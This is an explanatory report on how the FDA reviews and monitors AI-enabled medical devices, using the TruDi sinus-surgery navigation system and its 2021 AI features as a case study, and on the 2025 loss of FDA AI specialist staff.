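# The FDA's capacity to oversee AI medical devices and the Reuters investigation of February 2026

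## How the FDA reviews medical devices and learns of problems with them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. On 9 February 2026, the news agency Reuters reported that the FDA was struggling to keep pace with devices that use artificial intelligence (AI) after losing specialist staff. The main case in the investigation, which Tuoi Tre News carried as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), was TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Whether the FDA has the staff to oversee such devices depends on what the law requires it to check before a device goes on sale and on how it learns of problems afterwards.

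An AI-enabled device is a medical device with at least one software function that uses AI. The AI is usually machine learning, in which a program learns rules from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers of devices in every class must meet "general controls", which include registering with the agency, running a quality system and reporting adverse events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Class II devices usually also carry special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of product. In November 2026, for example, it issued a final order on software that analyzes pictures from a camera capsule the patient swallows. The special controls address risks including algorithm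 failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

A device's class largely determines its route to market. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Most Class II devices need a 510(k) clearance, named after section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, the maker must show that its device is "as safe and effective, that is, substantially equivalent," to a device already lawfully on the market, called the predicate.

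Some devices of low or moderate risk are so new that they have no predicate. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device goes into Class III if the agency finds it not substantially equivalent, so novelty alone would put these devices there. Through the De Novo route, the FDA instead examines the device on its own merits, aims to decide within 150 review days, and if satisfied creates a new device type in Class I or II. The FDA authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them, through De Novo in April 2018.

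Class III devices generally need premarket approval. The maker must produce clinical evidence for the device itself, because a comparison with an older product is not enough. "Authorized" covers all three routes, though news reports often use "approved" for any of them.

### One device through a 510(k)

Suppose a company has written software that outlines the liver on a CT scan and calculates the liver's volume, so that a surgeon can plan how much to remove. The software is a neural network, a kind of machine-learning program, and the company trained it on scans in which doctors had outlined the liver by hand.

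The company first looks for a predicate. According to the FDA's *Find a Predicate Device*, this may be a device lawfully on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress enacted the Medical Device Amendments, one that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that itself passed a 510(k). The company chooses a program that the FDA cleared six years ago, which also measures the liver but finds the edge of the organ with fixed rules about brightness.

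The next step is to compare the new program with its predicate. Both measure the liver for a surgeon, so the intended use is the same. If the company had also claimed that its software could tell a tumor from healthy tissue, the uses would differ and the company could not use this predicate. The technology does differ, but this is acceptable if the differences "do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness", an FDA phrase that appears in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide. The company argues that the same question applies to both programs, namely how closely the outline matches one an expert would draw. A reviewer who knows machine learning may want more than that, because a neural network can do well on scans like those it learned from and badly on others. This is much less of a worry with a fixed rule about brightness.

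Most of the evidence comes from bench tests, which involve no patients. The company runs its program on several hundred stored scans that it kept out of the training data. Radiologists outline the same livers by hand, and the company measures how much the two sets of outlines overlap and how much the volumes differ. A careful company also breaks the results down by scanner make, patient age and disease type. All this goes into the submission. The FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* describes the submission as an organized document, not a form, with some sections of a single page and others of 50 or more.

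The FDA usually decides within 90 days of review time, based on the company's submission, and does not inspect the factory first, according to an archived FDA page. The median AI-enabled device took 142 days from submission to clearance in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. If the reviewers agree that the two programs are equivalent, the company gets a letter like the one in FDA's *NuVasive Pulse System*, which reads, "You may, therefore, market the device". Sales can begin the same day, though some later changes to the software will need a new 510(k). If they do not find the programs equivalent, the new program falls into Class III, and the company must find a better predicate, try De Novo or seek premarket approval.

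### Why most AI-enabled devices take this route, without a trial on patients

FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI-enabled devices, of which 1,195 (96%) had come through 510(k). One reason is that the FDA has placed most such software in Class II. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* reported an order that moved certain programs for spotting breast cancer, lung nodules and tooth decay from Class III to Class II.

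The other reason is that predicates accumulate. A device that the FDA has classified through De Novo can serve as the predicate for later devices of its type, and those can then serve as predicates themselves, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*. For example, iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection, which searches mammograms for signs of cancer, needed premarket approval in March 2017, but its second version got a 510(k) clearance in December 2018. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers also satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices that had no AI features.

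Most of these devices therefore reach the market without a trial on patients. In a 510(k), the company has to show that the new device matches an older one, and it can often do so with stored images. For some diagnostic software, the FDA expects a study in which doctors read images with and without the program's help, but these studies can also use stored images. The company never has to show that patients live longer or have fewer complications because a surgeon had a better measurement of the liver.

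This is defensible because the risk is moderate, a professional usually checks the output, and a trial lasting several years might end after the company had replaced the software. But it leaves little evidence of benefit and more problems for surveillance after sale to catch. Lunde (2026) examined 1,357 devices in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* and found that only 34 had links to registered prospective trials.

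### Adverse event reports

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports from others to learn of problems. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to file an adverse event report after it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is 5 working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has designated the event for quick reporting. Importers have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and the manufacturer, and malfunctions to the manufacturer alone.

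Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient facilities have narrower reporting duties. If they suspect a device contributed to a death, they must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. For a serious injury, they must tell the manufacturer within the same period, or the FDA if they do not know who the manufacturer is. They must also send the FDA a yearly summary of these reports. They do not have to report malfunctions, and the rules do not cover doctors' offices.

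Anyone else may report problems voluntarily. *Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting for User Facilities and Voluntary Reporting* (Connell, 2020) describes MedWatch, the FDA program that takes reports from health professionals, patients and caregivers.

Under these rules, errors by the liver software can go unreported. If the program's outline leaves out part of the liver, but the surgeon notices and redraws it and nobody is hurt, the hospital does not have to report the error. The surgeon may report it to MedWatch or complain to the company, which must then judge whether the same error would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. If the surgeon does neither, the FDA will probably never hear of it. If the surgeon doesn't notice the error and the patient does badly, the staff may attribute the outcome to the disease.

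Reports go into MAUDE, a public database that holds mandatory reports from makers and importers since August 1996, according to the software vendor Greenlight Guru. An entry typically gives the device, its maker, the date, the type of event (death, injury or malfunction) and codes for the problem. A free-text account follows, often with the maker's comments. The FDA received several hundred thousand reports a year, according to its archived overview, *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*.

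The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that it redacts them to protect trade secrets, and that it sometimes receives several for one incident. A report does not establish what caused the event. MAUDE also does not record how often doctors used a device without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. In December 2026, the FDA hired the nonprofit ECRI to follow AI-enabled devices in hospitals more directly (ECRI, 2026).

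### Recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer removes or corrects a device that violates laws the FDA enforces. A correction may involve only new instructions or a software update, and the product can stay in use. The manufacturer normally starts the recall. If it doesn't, the FDA can order one when the device is defective and presents a risk of injury, according to *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

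The FDA then classifies the recall by how much harm the device could do. A Class I recall means there is a reasonable chance of serious injury or death. Class II means the device may cause a temporary or reversible injury, or has a remote chance of causing a serious one. Class III means harm is unlikely. Device risk classes are numbered in the opposite order, with Class I the lowest risk, and a Class II device can have a Class I recall.

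The FDA may warn the public before a recall notice is ready. *CDRH New* (2026), a log of announcements from the FDA's device center, lists a 27 August 2026 early alert about a Medtronic device that delivers acid-monitoring capsules to the esophagus, and a 15 September notice of the device's removal. Companies recalled devices of all kinds more than 1,100 times in 2025, and 145 of those recalls were Class I, according to the Taiwanese journalist 康 (2026), in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*.

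### The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

The usual measure of the FDA's workload in this field is its online list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The first two entries, PAPNET and AutoPap, date from 1995 and are systems for screening Pap smears, the cell samples that laboratories check for cervical cancer. IntuitionLabs credits PAPNET as the first AI-enabled device, but AutoPap got its approval about six weeks earlier. The list has few entries from the two decades that followed. The figures below are IntuitionLabs' count, by date of decision, from the version of the list that the FDA posted on 4 September 2026.

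| Date of decision | New entries | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 42 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 232 |
| 2020 | 114 | 346 |
| 2021 | 129 | 475 |
| 2022 | 162 | 637 |
| 2023 | 226 | 863 |
| 2024 | 235 | 1,098 |
| 2025 | 335 | 1,433 |
| 2026, to 29 June | 181 | 1,614 |

The FDA authorized about twice as many AI medical devices in 2025 as in 2022. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reported that radiology accounted for 76% of the 1,430 devices in an analysis.

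Published totals vary mostly because the FDA's list lags behind its decisions. Reuters' figure of 1,357 comes from the December 2025 version, which covered decisions through 29 September. The Congressional Research Service gave about 1,450 on 10 June 2026, six days before the FDA posted an update. The newest exact count is 1,614, from September. Small differences between counts mean little because the FDA also revises the list for past years. Trade reports, for example, had put the total for the end of 2025 at 1,451, while the table gives 1,433.

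The FDA compiles the list itself, mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions and in device classifications. It warns that the list is "not a comprehensive resource", and the method will tend to miss devices whose summaries do not mention AI. The total also overstates the number of products, because each entry is an authorization and one product can have several. Aidoc's BriefCase, which flags urgent scans for radiologists, has four entries dated 2019 or earlier. The entries range from whole MRI scanners to Apple's hypertension notification feature, which the FDA cleared in September 2025.

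### Software outside the FDA's remit

The list also leaves out software that the law does not treat as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software for administering health care facilities, encouraging a healthy lifestyle unconnected with any disease, keeping electronic patient records, and storing, transferring or displaying certain data and results.

The Act also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, a test that an opaque neural network may well fail. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify, so radiology programs remain devices. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether a product is excluded. The distinction matters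 because makers of excluded software need no clearance and have no duty to report the software's failures.

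## 2018 to 2023: how TruDi and its AI features reached the market

TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat (ENT) surgeons where the tip of an instrument is while they work inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, began selling it in 2018 and added AI features in 2021. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024. The FDA cleared versions of the system in 2018, 2020 and 2023, and the public summaries of those clearances contain no mention of AI. Acclarent probably released the 2021 features without an FDA reviewer examining them first, but no public document confirms this or rules it out.

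### How TruDi locates an instrument

The sinuses lie next to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. The bone separating the sinuses from these structures is less than a millimeter thick in places. Surgeons usually operate through the nostrils, using an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera, to see. TruDi also shows them the instrument's position on a CT or MR scan taken before the operation.

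According to the FDA's public summary of version 3, which the medical-software consultancy Innolitics republishes, an emitter pad produces a weak magnetic field around the patient's head. The field induces a current in a small sensor in the instrument's tip, and the system calculates the tip's position from that current ten times a second. A tracker on the patient's forehead lets the software correct for head movements.

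This gives the position of the tip relative to the equipment, but the surgeon needs to know where it is relative to the patient's anatomy. In a step called registration, the surgeon records reference points on the patient's face with a probe, and the software lines them up with the same points on the scan. An icon on the scan then shows where the tip is. If the registration is wrong, every later position on the screen will be wrong too.

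TruDi's accuracy specification is a root mean square (RMS) error of 2 mm. RMS error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors get extra weight. In bench tests against the known position of a very precise robot, TruDi's average error was 0.55 mm. In a simulated procedure that included registration to a CT scan, the error was 1.2 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. That gives an RMS error of √(1.2² + 0.2²), or about 1.22 mm, well within the specification.

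However, the specification limits a kind of average, so a system can meet it even if some readings are off by more than 2 mm. The simulated test also leaves out some errors that can occur with a patient, such as those caused by skin shifting when the probe presses on it.

### What the 2021 features added

On 30 September 2021, Acclarent (2021) announced a software package for TruDi with two features, TruSeg and TruPath. It promoted them on Twitter in October.

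TruSeg automatically outlines and labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan taken before surgery, a task known as segmentation. During surgery, the system alerts the surgeon when a tracked instrument approaches a labeled structure. For TruPath, the surgeon chooses two points, and the software calculates the shortest valid path between them that does not cross bone.

Acclarent wrote that the package used "a machine learning algorithm" but did not explain which part did what. The labeling very likely depends on machine learning, because outlining organs on scans is one of its standard uses. The path calculation may not, because once the bone has been located, an ordinary search program can find the shortest route through the open space.

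### Tracking errors and AI errors

TruDi can mislead a surgeon in different ways, and only some of them involve AI. In a tracking error, the screen shows the instrument in the wrong place. This can happen because registration was poor, the forehead tracker slipped, metal distorted the magnetic field, or the software had wrong information about the instrument's shape. All of these could happen before 2021.

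In a labeling error, TruSeg outlines a structure wrongly even though the icon is in the right place. Studying the scan may reveal that the artery and its label do not match, but a surgeon who relies on the alert may not look. TruPath can also draw a route through a gap that is not there, for example if the software misses a thin wall of bone.

The errors can also add up. Suppose an instrument's tip is really 4 mm from a carotid artery and the system is set to warn at 5 mm. The label puts the artery wall 2 mm too far away, and tracking error adds another 1.2 mm to the apparent gap. The software then calculates a gap of 7.2 mm and gives no warning, leaving the surgeon unaware of the errors.

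An investigator would need the labeled scan and a record of where the system placed the tip to find out which part failed. Version 2 could not archive patient data, and Acclarent added that function only in version 3. Both operations that later led to lawsuits over TruDi took place before the FDA cleared version 3, so the records needed to distinguish a tracking error from an AI error may not exist.

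Most of the injury reports that Reuters reviewed allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were, according to the text in Tuoi Tre News. Taken literally, this describes tracking errors, but the reports are short, and a surgeon who got no warning near an artery might describe the problem in similar words.

### The clearances of 2018 and 2020

The FDA cleared the first version on 10 March 2018 through a Special 510(k), according to Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)*. A Special 510(k) is a shorter review for certain changes to a manufacturer's own cleared device. The predicate was the CARTO ENT Navigation System, which used the same magnetic tracking. The company tested the new system against a robot and on cadavers, and submitted no patient data. MPO (2018), a trade magazine, reported the launch and the clearance that May. Surgeons had carried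 out the first cases on 16 April.

Until 2019, the FDA reserved Special 510(k)s for changes that did not affect the device's intended use or basic technology. It then relaxed the rule. A maker can now use this route if the change either needs no testing or can be tested with well-established methods, and if reviewers can judge the results from a summary or a risk analysis. The FDA aims to decide within 30 days.

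The FDA took longer to clear version 2, doing so on 30 January 2020 after 149 days, according to Innolitics. The first version was for sinus procedures only, and the company now wanted to sell the system for other ENT operations and for surgery on the base of the skull. It therefore named a second predicate, the Fiagon Navigation System, which the FDA had already cleared for a wider range of operations. In bench tests, the system located instruments to within 2 mm and measured their angle to within 6 degrees. The company again tested it on cadavers, with no patients.

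The record for version 2 names Biosense Webster (Israel), another Johnson & Johnson company, as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. Acclarent has since argued in court that it only distributed TruDi. Either company could have filed for clearance, which complicates any search for a missing one.

| Date | Event | FDA action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2018 | First version, for sinus procedures | Special 510(k) clearance |
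| 30 January 2020 | Version 2, for wider ENT and skull base surgery | 510(k) clearance after 149 days |
| 30 September 2021 | Acclarent announces TruSeg and TruPath | No clearance identified |
| 21 July 2023 | Version 3 | Special 510(k) clearance after 28 days |
| 21 September 2023 | Recall of version 2.3.1 when used with the TruDi curette | Class II recall |

### Version 3, and a summary without AI

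The FDA received the submission for version 3 on 23 June 2023 and cleared it on 21 July. The submission was a Special 510(k) without a predetermined change control plan, according to *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, a page in an online database of clearances.

The predicate was the January 2020 version. In the public summary, the company described the intended use and tracking technology as unchanged. Most of the additions it listed were modest, such as sturdier cables, an optional touchpad mouse and support for more instruments. Under "software enhancements", it listed "segmentation manual editing" and "path to target 3D visualization", which closely match TruSeg and TruPath, features that had been on sale for almost two years.

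The summary does not mention AI or machine learning, and it gives no figure for how accurately the software labels anatomy. The listed tests cover location accuracy, electrical safety, a simulated procedure and whether the software's functions work. They include no comparison with outlines drawn by experts. The function tests may have included the labels, but checking that a function runs properly would not show how often it puts a label in the right place.

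The phrase "manual editing" suggests that the software already produced outlines for the surgeon to edit. If so, the company asked the FDA to clear an editing tool for a feature that does not appear in any earlier public summary. Alternatively, the company may have been presenting the whole labeling feature to the FDA for the first time, under a name that left out the AI.

According to the public record, the FDA cleared version 3 on the basis of bench tests that measured how well it tracks instruments. Reviewers may have known more, since the FDA cautions that its public summaries leave out most of the information in a submission.

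### Whether the 2021 features had their own clearance

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the FDA did not issue a new clearance for TruSeg and TruPath before Acclarent announced them in 2021. The predicate for version 3 is the January 2020 version, although a company would normally compare a new version with the most recent one the FDA had cleared. Acclarent's 2021 announcement does not mention a clearance for either feature, though its 2018 launch notice did report one for TruDi. When the FDA recorded a recall of TruDi software in September 2023, it listed version 2.3.1 under the January 2020 clearance.

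Lists of clearances are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *TruDi Probe*, a page in another device database, lists clearances for a probe and a curette in 2020, a shaver blade in 2022 and version 3 in 2023, but none for the navigation system between 2020 and 2023. However, the page lists only 11 clearances for Acclarent, while *Acclarent, Inc*, a company profile in the database that covers version 3, counts 44. The shorter list also omits the 2018 and 2020 clearances of TruDi itself, so the lack of one between 2020 and 2023 proves little.

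The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices covers filings by any company, but the version that runs to September 2025 has none of the three TruDi clearances. It also has no entry for Acclarent or Biosense Webster between January 2020 and the end of September 2021, when a clearance for the new features would have had to appear. The list does include similar products, such as ENT EM, Brainlab's ENT navigation system, which the FDA cleared in April 2023 under the same product code as TruDi, and software for Biosense Webster's CARTO 3 heart-mapping system. However, the list could miss a clearance whose public summary did not mention AI.

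In Texas, a woman who had undergone sinus surgery asked a court to let her question Acclarent under oath before she decided whether to sue. According to Yeary (2024), a lawyer who writes about drug and device litigation, the company offered to disclose in a sworn statement who supplied the AI and whether the FDA had approved its inclusion. She refused because she wanted to get the information through a deposition. The trial court ordered one in April 2024, according to Bishop in *AI Litigation Update*, but an appeals court overturned the order that June.

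The offer also raises the possibility that an outside supplier provided the AI and held a clearance for it under its own name. That clearance would not necessarily have covered the AI's use in TruDi, because alerting a surgeon during an operation is a different task from labeling a scan at a desk.

The most likely explanation is that the company wrote a letter to file, an internal record of why a change to a cleared device needs no new 510(k). This is an inference, because nobody has published such a letter and companies rarely do.

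### When a software change needs a new 510(k)

FDA regulations (21 CFR 807.81) require a new 510(k) before a maker sells a device with a major change to its intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The maker decides whether a change meets this test. If it decides the change does not, it records its reasons and can release the update without telling the FDA.

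In October 2017, the FDA published *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*, guidance on how to apply the test to software. The guidance is not binding, but makers generally follow it. A change needs no new 510(k) if its only purpose is to strengthen cybersecurity or to bring the device back to the specification that the FDA cleared. The maker should probably file for any other change that introduces a new way for the device to cause significant harm, or that adds or alters a safeguard against such harm. It should also file if the change could significantly affect how the device performs its clinical job. The maker should compare the new software with the version that the FDA last cleared, so that a series of small updates cannot avoid review.

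The case for a new 510(k) for TruSeg is strong. An alert that warns a surgeon near the brain guards against serious harm, and the cleared version of TruDi did not have one. The alert also creates a new risk, because a surgeon may go further than before while waiting for a warning that does not come. Acclarent cautioned in its own announcement that inaccurate navigation could injure the eye sockets or the central nervous system. In the same announcement, a surgeon who was a paid consultant to the company praised the technology as a way to "avoid unintended consequences", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the feature has no significant effect on safety.

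The case on the other side is that TruDi's intended use stayed the same, since it still helped surgeons guide instruments to a target. The tracking may not have changed either. The surgeon could still see the original scan, the position of the instrument's tip and the endoscope view, so the company could have argued that a wrong label left the surgeon no worse off than no label. This argument fits TruPath better than TruSeg, because a surgeon can look at a suggested route before the operation and reject it.

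The argument is weaker for TruSeg, because people come to depend on alarms. Based on the public evidence, the labeling and alerts probably needed a new 510(k) under the 2017 guidance. But this depends on the company's risk analysis, which is not public. For example, the company may have had test results showing that TruSeg almost never misplaced an artery.

The FDA can read a letter to file when it inspects a company. If it disagrees with the reasoning, it can treat sales of the changed device as illegal and send a warning letter. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Reuters that the agency does not discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters. We can therefore infer little about the FDA's view of the 2021 update from the lack of any public objection.

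### The recall of September 2023

Two months after the FDA cleared version 3, the company recalled software version 2.3.1 for use with the TruDi curette, a scraping instrument. When the two were used together, the screen showed the tip of the curette in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists longer surgery, a leak of the fluid around the brain, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull among the possible results.

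The recall covered 141 systems in 29 states and the District of Columbia. On 21 September 2023, the company told customers in writing to stop using the affected curettes with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2. Customers could keep the curettes because the fault was in the software. The FDA classified the recall as Class II, the middle of three classes.

The AI features were probably not involved. They do not appear in the record, and a curette whose tip appears in the wrong place is a tracking error. A wrong label or path would also cause trouble with any instrument, but this fault affected only the curette, which suggests that the software had the wrong information about that type of instrument.

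The recall shows how a software update can harm the basic function of a navigation system. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and listed the faulty version under the January 2020 clearance. This suggests that the company changed the software after that clearance without a new 510(k), and that the change, or one like it, broke the tracking of an instrument that the FDA had cleared separately in August 2020. A reviewer might not have caught the error, since reviewers mostly read a company's test results and do not run the device themselves. But a new 510(k) would have made the company show which instruments it had tested with the new software.

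The repair itself would not normally need a new 510(k). Version 2.3.2 corrected the position of the curette tip, and the 2017 guidance exempts changes that only restore a device to its cleared specification.

### Predetermined change control plans

In December 2022, Congress gave device makers another way to update their software when it passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which allows the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A company describes future changes in its application, and once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

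The FDA issued a draft of its guidance on these plans for AI in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, a law firm's summary. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test each change and deliver it to users, including the results that a change must achieve before release.
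- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and how the maker will control the risks.

For TruSeg, a plan might have allowed the company to retrain the software every year on scans from more hospitals. The protocol could have required each new version to place the wall of the carotid artery within 1 mm of where experts drew it in 95% of a fixed set of test scans. The FDA would have agreed to this threshold beforehand, and the company could not have released a version under the plan if it fell short. The FDA's files, and perhaps the public record, would then have included an accuracy standard, which the TruDi summaries lack. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, but there is no public indication of what that figure measured.

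The law came too late for the 2021 launch. Even if it had existed, using a plan to add AI to TruDi would not have been easy. The company would have had to describe the labeling feature in its application for version 2, at least 20 months before the launch, in enough detail for the FDA to judge how the company would test it. A 510(k) for the first version of TruSeg, with a plan for later updates, would have been more realistic. The main difference would therefore have come from the 510(k), because a plan can only follow an FDA review.

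Congress also barred makers from citing a version changed under the plan as a predicate for a later device, though they can still cite the version that the FDA reviewed. Without this rule, successive comparisons could lead to devices very different from any the agency had examined. Version 3 of TruDi has no plan, so any significant change to its software still needs a new 510(k), and the company decides which changes are significant.

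### The dispute over predicates without AI

Manufacturers have long presented new devices as updates of old ones. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, argues that AI adds uncertainty to these comparisons when the older device had no AI. He told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI-enabled technologies are safe and effective, and that the system relies on manufacturers to do a good job.

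His concern is clearest with a feature like TruSeg. A comparison with an older navigation system can show that the new one tracks instruments just as well, but not how often it mislabels an artery, because the older system labeled nothing and so has no error rate to match. Unless the FDA asks for separate evidence, the comparison leaves out the new part of the device.

The industry says the FDA can ask for that evidence. AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, wrote to Congressman Ami Bera that the agency's existing authorities are "robust and flexible" enough for AI. AdvaMed was answering a request for information about AI in health care, not replying to Everhart, but its letter bears on his argument. Under the 510(k) rules, the FDA does not have to accept a weak comparison. It can refuse clearance if new technology raises different questions of safety. Otherwise, it can still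 require tests of the AI on scans the software has not seen before.

AdvaMed is right about the FDA's powers over a device under review. A reviewer can demand good evidence about new software even when the predicate is old, and requiring every AI device to cite an AI predicate would not by itself produce better tests. But these powers help only if the reviewer knows that the AI is there and has the time and expertise to examine it. TruDi is a harder case than the one Everhart describes, because its public summaries do not show the company defending the AI by comparison with an older device, or the FDA considering the AI at all.

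Flexible authority does little about a change that a maker judges too minor to submit. The FDA could bring more of these changes under review without a new law, for example by stating in its software guidance that adding machine learning to a device used in surgery calls for a new 510(k). In its letter, AdvaMed asked for lighter regulation in another area, clinical decision support. It urged the FDA to revise its guidance so that AI software that gives a single recommendation in line with common treatment guidelines would not automatically count as a device.

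## 2022 to 2026: the hiring and loss of the FDA's AI specialists

To demand good evidence about AI software, the FDA needs staff who know what to ask for. From about 2022, it hired scientists to do this, mostly for imaging and radiology devices. Many of them left or lost their jobs in early 2025, when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. The FDA's device center, CDRH, shrank by about a fifth between 2024 and September 2025, according to FDA data. The number of AI specialists it lost is less certain, because the figures come from unnamed current and former employees.

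### What the specialists did

One to six or more specialist colleagues may help the person leading a device review, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). For AI, the main source of help was the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability (DIDSR), part of CDRH's Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories.

A former employee told Reuters that the scientists tried to "break" the AI models in devices. They tested algorithms in various clinical situations and checked whether performance declined over time, according to the article in Tuoi Tre News. To test the liver software described earlier, a scientist might use scans of badly scarred livers, scans from a brand of scanner missing from the training data, or scans taken after a hospital changed its scanner settings. These tests go further than most 510(k) reviews,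 which rely on the company's own results. Reuters did not report how many devices the scientists tested this way.

The scientists also tried to minimize "hallucinations", in which a model generates false information. For example, a program that sharpens blurred scans might add a detail that is not in the patient's body.

The scientists also sat with senior regulators and explained why they thought a product was or was not safe to use. "Some senior regulators have no idea how these technologies work," one former employee said. If that account is right, losing even a few scientists could affect decisions on many devices.

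DIDSR's office also researches how to test AI. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence Program*, a page about this research, lists gaps that the work is meant to fill, including a lack of methods for evaluating algorithms that keep learning and for monitoring AI devices after sale. Allyn reported in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America that, according to the division's director, Aldo Badano, such work produces "regulatory science tools", which companies can use voluntarily in early development.

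The Digital Health Center of Excellence, a separate unit of CDRH, worked mainly on policy. It develops guidance on digital health and communicates with industry, according to *Key digital and device leaders depart FDA* (Aguilar, 2025). Roughly speaking, DIDSR would work out how to measure a decline in a program's accuracy, and the Center of Excellence would write the guidance on what companies should do about it. The division was not strict, as the FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* lists support for device reviews among the Center of Excellence's tasks.

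Neither unit could examine AI that a company had not submitted to the FDA. The agency had already expanded its AI staff when it cleared version 3 of TruDi in July 2023, but the public summary of that clearance does not mention AI. The 2025 cuts came after all three TruDi clearances and after both operations that led to lawsuits, so they cannot explain what happened in those cases.

### Recruitment under the user-fee agreement

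DIDSR had grown to about 40 people by early 2025, and the Center of Excellence had about 30, according to the FDA insiders who spoke to Reuters. Recruiting was difficult because computer scientists often had to turn down higher pay in the private sector.

Much of the money came from user fees, which device makers pay to help fund FDA review. Under the agreement for 2023 to 2027, the FDA promised at least 144 hires in fiscal 2023, 42 in 2024 and 24 in 2025. Scott Whitaker, head of the trade association AdvaMed, said the agreement had enabled the agency to hire experts in AI, cybersecurity and medical software (Al-Faruque, 2025, *AdvaMed urges Trump administration to reverse FDA layoffs*).

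The hiring goals are a poor guide to how many people CDRH has, because a "hire" can be an FDA employee who moves from another job in the agency, and the goals do not subtract people who leave. The FDA could therefore reach 95% of its 2025 goal in a year when the center got much smaller. That goal had risen to 83 because the FDA had taken on a tougher target for giving companies early feedback. The agency made 79 hires and blamed the shortfall on the federal hiring freeze that began on 20 January 2025.

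### The firings and call-backs of February 2025

Over the Presidents' Day weekend in February 2025, the administration fired probationary employees across the government. Probationary employees have less protection against dismissal than other federal workers. Most had been in their jobs for less than two years, though the category also includes longer-serving staff who have recently changed positions. Whitaker attributed the heavy losses at CDRH to the user-fee agreement, which had led the center to hire quickly and left many of its newest specialists on probation. On this account, AI reviewers were vulnerable because they were new, not because the government singled out AI review for cuts.

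The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that one fired AI expert had received strong performance reviews, but that the dismissal letter cited poor performance. Quentin Moore, who reviewed AI and other medical software, had joined the imaging software team almost three years earlier, according to Regulatory Focus' *Firing of FDA probationary staff creates widespread uncertainty*. The firings immediately affected at least one review. Jason Brooke, a lawyer, had a meeting planned about a client's 510(k) when the lead reviewer phoned to say that the three experts due to attend had lost their jobs over the weekend.

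Whitaker had heard that the firings affected 230 to 240 people at CDRH. Early reports about AI staff varied widely:

- The fired AI expert estimated that about half of their division had gone. A current employee said the Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories had lost nearly a quarter of its staff.
- The New York Times reported that at least 25 AI experts had lost their jobs, according to Medical Economics.
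- STAT, a health news outlet, reported cuts of 10 of the 40 people who reviewed imaging devices and 40 on a team tied to AI research, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging industry lobbying group criticizes FDA staffing cuts*. If the team was DIDSR, 40 was probably its size and not its losses, since the division kept operating.

These figures predate the FDA's reversal of many of the firings. A week after the firings, its human resources staff spent the weekend calling people to ask them back. An industry source told BioPharma Dive that "most, if not all" of the fired CDRH staff were getting these calls, and a CDRH employee said that some people working on AI devices had returned. Another employee thought the agency had recalled "many or most CDRH reviewers" (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA rehires some laid-off staff, though some fear lasting damage to trust*). The FDA gave no official number,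 but Reuters put the planned rehires at about 300 across the agency.

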